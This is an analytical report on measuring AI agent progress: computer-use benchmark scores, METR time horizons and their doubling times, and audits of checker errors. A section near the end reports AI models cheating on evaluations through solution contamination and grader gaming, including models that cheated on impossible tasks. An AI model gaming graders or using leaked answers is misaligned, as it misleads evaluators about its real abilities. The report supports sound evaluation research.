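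The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. When both models could send several actions at once, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 (49.5% to 48.9%) but a lower success rate (13.0% to 18.2%). OpenAI's launch page gives only a partial score for Astra, 72.6%, which does not show how many tasks Astra finished and cannot be compared with Fable 5.1's 41.7%.

The two Snorkel AI rows for Opus 5 are the oddest. Every effort setting appears twice on the list, with success rates 3 to 13 points apart and no explanation. The top score of 44.33% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108, since 47 would be 43.5% and 48 would be 44.4%. It matches 43 out of 97, so that run may have left out some tasks, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic.

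Even without these problems, 108 tasks are far too few to put Opus 5 above Fable 5.1, because the 95% interval around 44.3% is about 9 points either way. The evidence for a rise since June is stronger, because the rise also appears within a single source. Anthropic's table for Opus 5 lists partial scores of 70.6% for Opus 5 and 55.7% for Opus 4.8. A fair summary is that the success rate rose from about a fifth to somewhere between 30% and 45%.

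### The arithmetic of long tasks

There is a simple argument for why long tasks should be hard. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, one wrong step ruins the task, and the steps are independent. Then for a task of n steps

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 74% of 30-step tasks and 4% of 318-step tasks. To complete half of the 318-step tasks, it would need to get 99.8% of its steps right.

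The formula fits the headline scores surprisingly well. An agent with p = 0.994 would complete 83% of 30-step tasks and 15% of 318-step tasks, close to the scores of leading agents on OSWorld and Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, respectively. Agents could therefore be equally good at both benchmarks and score lower on the longer one only because it gives them more chances to make a mistake, but the fit does not prove this.

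The results by task length don't support this. Opus 4.7 completed 20% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes. Tasks of 90 minutes or more take at least twice as long, so if the number of steps grows in proportion to human time, the formula predicts a success rate of at most 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But Opus 4.7 completed 16.7% of the tasks that take between 90 and 137 minutes, as did GPT-5.5.

One reason is that agents can repair errors. An agent that clicks the wrong tab loses only one step. If an agent with p = 0.99 caught and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand would do lasting damage, and it would complete 73% of 318-step tasks instead of 4%. This suggests that agents fail some long tasks because they spend only a small share of their effort on repair.

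Failures at different steps are also not independent. Some tasks contain a single obstacle that an agent can't get past, such as the moving pop-up, and others contain none. An agent that always completed one fifth of the tasks and never completed the rest would score 20%, and its success would not depend on the number of steps. A mistake can also cause later ones. If an agent misreads the reimbursement rules at step 9, it may carry out the next 480 steps perfectly and still fill in the form wrongly.

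The number of steps depends on the agent as well as the task. An agent that is lost takes more steps, so a long run may be a result of failure as much as a cause. Yuan and colleagues conclude that trends in time horizon, which the research group METR measures mainly on software tasks, carry over only partly to general computer use.

### Repetitive work and professional work

*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tests a different sort of long job, in which the agent repeats much the same work many times. Its 100 tasks include entering a stack of receipts into an expense form and grading a class's exam papers, and each takes people roughly 50 to 200 steps. The best agent, GPT-5.4 with its built-in computer use, filled in 68% of the individual fields correctly and got 51% of the subtasks, such as a single receipt, entirely right. Five people working under the same setup got 88% of the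 fields and 81% of the subtasks right.

GPT-5.4 is the newest model in the study, so the gap has probably narrowed since. The human result also helps interpret the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboards, which list no human score. If people get 81% of subtasks right and their errors are independent, they would complete five in a row without a mistake only about a third of the time, so full completion of a long task is a hard standard for people too.

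Wu and colleagues also tried to remove the problem of length. They had a coordinating program split each job into single items and pass them one at a time to a fresh agent. If sheer length were the trouble, this should have helped, but the share of correct subtasks fell from 25% to 16%. (This experiment used an older system built on GPT-5.)

In one run the first four receipts went in correctly. The fifth agent wrongly decided that the uploaded receipts were mistakes, removed them, looked for the files in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth agent found a form with its numbers already filled in, took its instruction to mean that it only had to upload a receipt, and reported success. All the agents worked on the same form, so splitting the job didn't keep one agent's errors from affecting the others. Showing the original agent one human demonstration worked much better and raised the share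 of correct subtasks to 41%.

Agents' Last Exam covers professional tasks with results that a checker can verify. Agents can use code, files and web services freely, and only 34% of the public tasks have a graphical program as the main tool. On the current version, V1.1, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 4 at 46.7%. The best agents therefore still fail about half of the tasks, even though most tasks don't rely mainly on a graphical program.

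OpenAI gives the older GPT-6 Astra a score of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam without saying which version of the test it used. OpenAI's newer model scored 12 points lower, but it is much more likely that the test or the way OpenAI ran it changed than that the model got worse. The three leading scores are not broken down by task length, so readers can't tell from them whether agents fail because the work is long or because it takes expertise.

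## Measuring progress by the length of task an agent can finish

Benchmarks generally saturate, as OSWorld nearly has, and a score on an old benchmark can't be converted into a score on its harder successor. So no single success rate can show how far AI has come since 2019, when the best models would have scored zero on either version of OSWorld.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a scale that covers the whole period. They worked at METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. They estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can finish with a 50% success rate. Researchers can add harder tasks later and keep the same unit if they time people on them in the same way.

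The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its estimates, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Without them, GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's models of 2019 and 2020, would have scored zero on everything. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a set of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One of these, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes about nine minutes, and another, writing a script to convert data between formats, takes 56. The last seven are machine-learning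 research problems from a set called RE-Bench, and each counts as eight hours.

The researchers then timed people doing the tasks. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted the HCAST tasks in the same computer environment as the agents, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. METR staff did the very short tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

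They then ran 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, giving each model about eight attempts per task and mostly using the same simple harness. Programs scored the attempts, and the researchers converted each score to a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, they used human performance as the threshold for passing.

Success rates fell fairly steadily as tasks got longer, if length is on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one equal step. For each model, Kwa and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With length in doublings, it is

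chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls with each doubling of t. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so the chance is 50% whatever the slope.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 1-hour task is two halvings below the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and the chance of success is about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the chance is about 23%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, which puts the 80% horizon at about 48 minutes. The 99% horizon on the same curve is just over a minute.

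So the same agent has a horizon of one minute, 48 minutes or four hours, depending on how much reliability the user needs. The gap is about this large in practice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

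An agent's chance of finishing a particular task can also be far from 50%, even if the task is as long as the agent's 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### A doubling time that depends on the period

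Model horizons in the 2025 paper rose exponentially with release date. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days). They calculated the interval from 10,000 random resamples of the tasks and runs. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon together.

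Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which used the same method on 228 tasks and found a shorter doubling time for models released since 2023. Independent analysts, including ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had also noticed a speed-up. The fourth column of the table converts each doubling time into growth per year.

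| Models released | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | original set | 212 days | 3.3 times | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2023 to early 2025 | original set without the shortest tasks | 191 days | 3.8 times | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 | original set | 104 days | 11 times | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 | original set | about 185 days | 3.9 times | ryan_greenblatt |
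| January to August 2025 | original set | about 135 days | 6.5 times | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2023 onward | original set | 165 days | 4.6 times | METR |
| 2023 onward | enlarged set | 131 days | 6.9 times | METR |

The two estimates for 2024 differ by almost a factor of two, so a doubling time from a single year is of little use. The longer series are steadier, but forecasts still depend heavily on which one is used. An agent with a 5-hour horizon would reach about 17 hours a year later on the 2019 trend and about 35 hours on the latest trend in the table.

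METR defends the exponential by arguing that it fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and that nothing yet suggests growth is slowing. This is a good answer to someone who expects the curve to flatten, but it doesn't help much in deciding between one steady exponential and a faster one that began around 2023 or 2024. The new estimate for models since 2023 also falls just inside the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days, so chance in the choice of tasks could account for the difference between those two rows.

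### Running out of long tasks

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans lets researchers compare old and new tasks, but the tasks can still become too easy. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need enough tasks near that length, including some that the model fails.

The original set was already short of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of it, counted just 14 tasks that took people between 1 and 4 hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were advancing. A developer whose training happened to help with a few of these tasks could move up the chart noticeably. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take over eight hours to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

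A month later, the new set was also nearly too easy to measure the best agents. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. But she had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours, and by March she thought this was much too low. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

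Small statistical choices matter more when a model passes nearly every task. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) described correcting a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

In May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and explains that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

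METR gave no horizon for the next model, Claude Mythos 5. Before its release in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of which no public model had solved before, and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR instead gave a verbal judgment, which is reasonable for a safety assessment but can't be plotted. It considered the model roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic, and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

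METR resumed reporting numbers on November 20 with a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase per year. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure rests largely on judgments of how long the work would take a person, whereas the 59-minute figure from early 2025 rested mostly on people METR had timed.

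Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) wrongly gives the original chart's doubling time as four months instead of seven, which makes it look as if the pace has barely changed.

### Whose hours they are

Even a measured task length depends heavily on who did the task. Kwa and colleagues compared times on five real issues from one of METR's own software projects and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. A fix that takes a maintainer 10 minutes could therefore count as a task of 50 minutes to 3 hours if a contractor is timed instead. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

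METR specifies that a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. Employers should expect an agent to be able to take over a much smaller amount of an experienced worker's time.

The times may also be too short because only successful attempts count toward a task's length, and only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Anyone who would have needed twice as long but gave up is left out of the average. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

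The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This is because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is too, and the slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, for example, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the trend would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not check this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

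Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether human time is an even scale of difficulty. A more flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, shows that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated the progress of models in 2023 and 2024, when many had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. It can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was already longer than 30 minutes.

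### Clean tasks and other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Real work is usually messier. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for messiness, giving one point for each of 16 features a task had, such as a limited resource that the worker could use up or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

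Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. But agents improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. On tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both halves. METR therefore argues that messiness shortens the time horizon without slowing its growth, and the evidence supports this within the range tested. That range does not include tasks as messy as writing a research paper. METR later found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is checked automatically.

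The November update includes a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. METR describes Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, and models a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". There are too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time.

Evidence from other domains supports the growth trend better than it supports the specific horizon lengths. Kwa and colleagues repeated the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source software, and found a doubling time of about 70 days. They suspect this is too fast because annotators underestimated how long the easiest fixes take people. In July 2025 METR looked at nine benchmarks in science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, and found rates of improvement generally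 similar to the original doubling every seven months. The horizons varied widely, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Time horizons for computer use appear to be at the lower end. Claude Opus 4.7 had a 20% success rate on the shortest tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which roughly implies a 50% horizon below 45 minutes for such work. Agents still failed at some things in that benchmark that are easy for people. The slightly older Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways besides subject, but those other differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 16 times.

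The time horizon allows a comparison across years that no single benchmark could provide. On self-contained software tasks with checkable results, it rose from seconds in 2019 to about an hour in early 2025 and many hours in 2026, and none of the objections comes close to reversing that trend. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day's work in any job, and METR itself rejects that reading.

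How far the two can diverge is in dispute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the two companies' horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes. The extrapolated horizons come from Epoch AI's index of general capability, not from METR's measurements, which adds a good deal of uncertainty. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own experienced staff would take, the gap between contractors and maintainers could also account for much of the difference, though probably not all of it. Epoch AI's own trial points the same way as Naam's comparison. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models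 real tasks from the organization's work, and none of them met the standard it expects of an employee.

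## Audits of benchmark scores

Success rates and time horizons both depend on the checker passing correct work and rejecting the rest. Several groups have reviewed tasks and recorded runs to test whether it does. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats a score as the output of four stages: designers build the tasks, the harness records what the agent did, the checker gives a verdict, and someone reports the results. Any stage can go wrong, and the final percentage doesn't show which one did.

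A task can be impossible by accident. One OSWorld task concerns the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery.

A recorded run can lack the evidence a reviewer needs. Dong and colleagues had two AI models review 150 recordings with screenshots and again without them. Without screenshots, one model changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13. Both also found fewer cases in which the checker had rejected good work. One found 8 instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

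The checker can reject a correct result. In WebArena, an agent correctly listed the five posts among a forum's top ten that recommended a single book, but the checker marked its answer as a failure.

A reported score can hide a change to the benchmark. *Surfer 2* (2025) explains that the developer of the computer-use agent Surfer 2 corrected 71 faulty task labels in WebArena and changed how it judged answers before publishing the agent's score. The corrections may well be improvements, but the score is no longer comparable with scores on the original labels. A leaderboard that lists both kinds of score in one column doesn't show that the tests differed.

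### OSWorld, task by task

In Epoch AI's review of OSWorld, one author classified every task and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. Most of the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed, so they are rounded judgments rather than exact counts.

The reviewers found errors serious enough to invalidate about 10% of the tasks, which they consider a normal rate for AI benchmarks. Sometimes the stored answer is wrong. For one price calculation task, the reviewers got 25.27, but the stored answer is 24.93. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that they could not identify.

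Some checkers are too strict. One task asks for rental cars at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires the pick-up and drop-off times to be 12 PM, which isn't in the instruction. Other checkers are too lax. In another task, the user wants to zoom out a little from a spreadsheet open at 260%. The checker tests only whether the zoom level went down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

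Nearly half of OSWorld's tasks need little or no work with a mouse. An agent can do about 15% of the tasks entirely by typing commands in a terminal. In another 30% or so, it can replace much of the clicking with commands and short scripts, for example to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet. Even agents without special code tools sometimes do this. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download software packages for editing spreadsheets. OSWorld's rules allow this, so a model can raise its score by improving at code without improving at using a screen.

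Tasks that use live websites can also break when the sites change. For one hotel search, the checker looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign of the site would make the task unsolvable. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that changes to websites had already broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks. They estimate that this lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. This estimate is better read as an upper limit, because 13 is 28% of 46, and the agent would have lost that much only if it would otherwise have passed all 13 tasks. The broken tasks make up less than 4% of the whole benchmark.

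XLANG Lab's own repairs affected far more tasks. The July 2025 update changed most of the instructions and checkers, and the lab had revised about another 10% of the instructions by the time of Epoch AI's review. Each repair makes new scores more accurate but harder to compare with old ones. Epoch AI calls such revisions highly unusual for a benchmark that isn't meant to change, and warns that removing obstacles from the tasks can look like progress in the models.

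### A second look at 150 failures

Dong and colleagues sampled runs instead of tasks. In July 2026, they drew a sample of 150 public recordings of runs marked as failures on five benchmarks, 57 of them from OSWorld. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed all 150 without seeing the other's answers. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs: all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. For the other 46 runs, the final label is the one both models gave.

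The reviewers called a verdict wrong if the checker rejected a task the agent had done (a false failure) or if the task itself was broken. By this standard, 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%.

| Benchmark | Runs reviewed | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
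| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The differences make sense given how the checkers work. WebArena's five false failures were good answers that its text matching rejected. On AssistantBench, agents ran into dead search engines and robot checks on the live web. The reviewers found no errors in WorkArena's database checks, but with only 24 runs, the true error rate could be above 10%. The overall 15.3% depends on how many runs the researchers took from each benchmark, so it isn't an error rate for agent benchmarks in general.

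The estimated error rate also depends on who reviews the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other human group judged 20.2% wrong. These runs are harder than average because they include all the cases the models disagreed on. Even so, the spread between reviewers is about as wide as the statistical interval, which doesn't account for differences between reviewers.

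The audit also examined how agents failed, which a failure verdict alone does not show. In 36 of the 122 genuine failures, the main problem was that the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent on WorkArena clicked the same button 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

For OSWorld, 8 of the 57 failures were really successes, or 14%. As an illustration, suppose the same was true of the failures behind the AI Index's 66.3%. Then

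corrected success rate = 66.3% + 14% × (100% − 66.3%) ≈ 71%

The 14% comes from only 57 runs, so its 95% interval is about 7% to 25%, which would put the corrected rate between 69% and 75%.

A fuller check of one agent suggests the correction may need to be larger. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the repaired OSWorld, where it scored 55.9%. Two researchers then reviewed all of the roughly 159 failures and agreed that 34 (21%) were successes. Counting these would raise the score to about 65%. In one case, the agent had to rename a photo of Mount Hua after the mountain and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The checker accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but not that name.

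### Wrong passes

Dong and colleagues sampled only runs that had failed, so their audit could only raise scores. As they acknowledge, it says nothing about how often a checker passes bad work. A full correction needs both error rates:

corrected rate = measured rate + f × (1 − measured rate) − s × measured rate

Here f is the share of scored failures that were actually successes, and s is the share of scored successes that were actually failures. If f is 14%, the two corrections cancel out at a score of 66.3% when s is about 7%. At a score of 86%, they cancel out when s is only 2.3%, because there are fewer failures to correct. False successes therefore matter more as scores rise, but most audits have looked for false failures.

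Cui and colleagues reviewed every run that OSWorld's scripts had passed and found no false successes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone had about 200 passes, so its true rate of false successes is probably below 1.5%, provided the reviewers missed nothing. A rate this low is plausible for OSWorld because most of its scripts check for a specific final state that an agent is unlikely to reach by accident. The lax zoom checker would pass a bad result only if an agent zoomed out extremely far.

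Human reviewers can miss agents' mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 web runs that earlier human reviewers had apparently accepted as successes. The expert rejected 8 of them. In one rejected run, the agent was asked to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

AI judges make similar mistakes. They are appealing because they can accept a good answer that is worded unexpectedly, but they can also accept a bad one that looks finished. *OSReward* (2026) collects runs that people marked as failures, including one that several AI judges had accepted. In one of its cases, an agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source data were nonzero.

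Some benchmarks pass failed attempts and also fail successful ones. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, partly because it ignores irrelevant material in an answer and accepts some empty replies. Dong and colleagues found that it also marks some successful attempts as failures. A newer human audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), covers all 165 tasks in a shortened version of WebArena and measures false failures in four setups with GPT-5.5. Until someone measures both errors on the same runs, we won't know whether WebArena scores are too high or too low overall.

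### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned problems like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions for people who build or use agent tests. It has three parts:

- Task validity: an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity: a positive verdict should mean that the agent really did the task.
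- Reporting: the designers should disclose known flaws, estimate their effect, and give measures of uncertainty and suitable baselines.

Researchers applied a checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting.

The clearest example is the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service test. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Publishing the do-nothing score next to the others would have exposed the problem. On OSWorld, an agent that does nothing scores only about 8%.

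### Known answers and unearned credit

An agent can also pass a properly built task without having the ability the task tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman distinguish two ways this happens. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the scoring to get credit for work that misses the point of the task. CAISI searched the records of its own tests for examples.

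Rates of contamination and grader gaming were mostly low. Contamination led to successful solutions in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The rate of grader gaming was at least 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on an internal security benchmark. The true rates may be higher, since the search may have missed cases. The rates also varied by model. On Cybench, CAISI counted three cases of answers found online for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it tested.

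Other tests found much larger effects. The full write-up from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cites an experiment in which blocking a site that hosted many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. It also describes tests in which researchers made the tasks impossible to solve honestly, so any pass required cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. That would be a serious problem for measuring progress, because scores would rise partly through better cheating.

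Britain's AI Security Institute found no such clear link between attempted cheating and capability in its cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and the institute considers training methods an important influence. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since a model may behave differently when there is no honest way to pass.

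Audits can more easily show how much unearned credit a benchmark allows than how much agents have received. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. They then closed the loopholes it had found in OSWorld and WebArena within three rounds of repairs. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported that a similar program from related work at Berkeley scored 73% on OSWorld. Both programs were looking for loopholes, so their scores don't show that any agent on a leaderboard got its points this way.

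### Two coding tests that OpenAI gave up

Cheating during a run leaves traces in the record, but if a model saw the answers during training, the run may look normal. Exposure to answers in training was one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had engineers review 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the instructions, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the company picked tasks that models found hard, but the flawed tasks still make up at least 16% of the full set.

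The second problem was contamination. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. In one, the model's reasoning drew on knowledge of a later version of the software.

The two problems together make a high score hard to interpret. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If 16% of the tasks are nearly impossible, an agent that had not memorized solutions could score only about 84%, and further gains would mostly measure memorization.

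OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, but later in 2026 withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The company's AI-assisted review found that 27.4% were broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

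The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that accept incomplete fixes explain some of these passes, but they are the main problem in only 4% to 9% of the tasks. The other passes presumably came from correctly guessing unstated requirements, or from memory.

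OSWorld may be close to the same situation. Its top verified score is 90.2%, and about 10% of its tasks have serious errors, so a score much above 90% would require passing invalid tasks. The 90% limit is approximate because some invalid tasks are too easy rather than impossible, and the maintainers may have fixed others since the review.

### Could faults explain the rise on OSWorld?

A constant fault in a benchmark raises or lowers every year's scores but doesn't create a trend. If 10% of tasks are impossible every year, each score is 90% of what it should be, and a sevenfold rise is still sevenfold. A fault distorts the trend when it grows, shrinks or affects newer agents differently. On OSWorld, the rise to explain is about 74 points, from 12.24% in April 2024 to Claude Fable 5's verified 86.0% in August 2026.

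The repairs affected the trend, because they came between those dates. The students completed 72% of the original tasks, so at most 28% can have been impossible. Even if the repairs turned all of those into passes, that would explain only 28 of the 74 points. Clearer instructions may also have made other tasks easier, which this estimate doesn't include. But after the main repair, verified scores with the same limit of 100 steps still rose 23 points, from 62.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 86.0% for Fable 5, while the later revisions that Epoch AI counted affected only about 10% of the tasks.

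False failures make both early and late scores too low. If 14% of failures in 2024 were also false, that year's score of 12% rises to about 25%. This correction is probably too large, because a weak agent produces little correct work for the checker to reject. If the checker instead rejects a fixed share of correct work, the score rises to about 13%. Cui and colleagues also reviewed a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which scored 22.4%. Their published figures imply a correction of roughly 6 to 8 points, which is between those two corrections. Under either assumption, the corrected rise is more than 60 points.

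Live websites affect about 10% of the tasks, and changes to those sites mostly break tasks, which would hide progress. Agents' use of commands and scripts affects how to interpret the rise in scores, but it can't explain the whole rise. Even if Fable 5 passed all of the roughly 45% of tasks that an agent can do largely without the mouse, it would still have to pass about three quarters of the rest to reach 86%.

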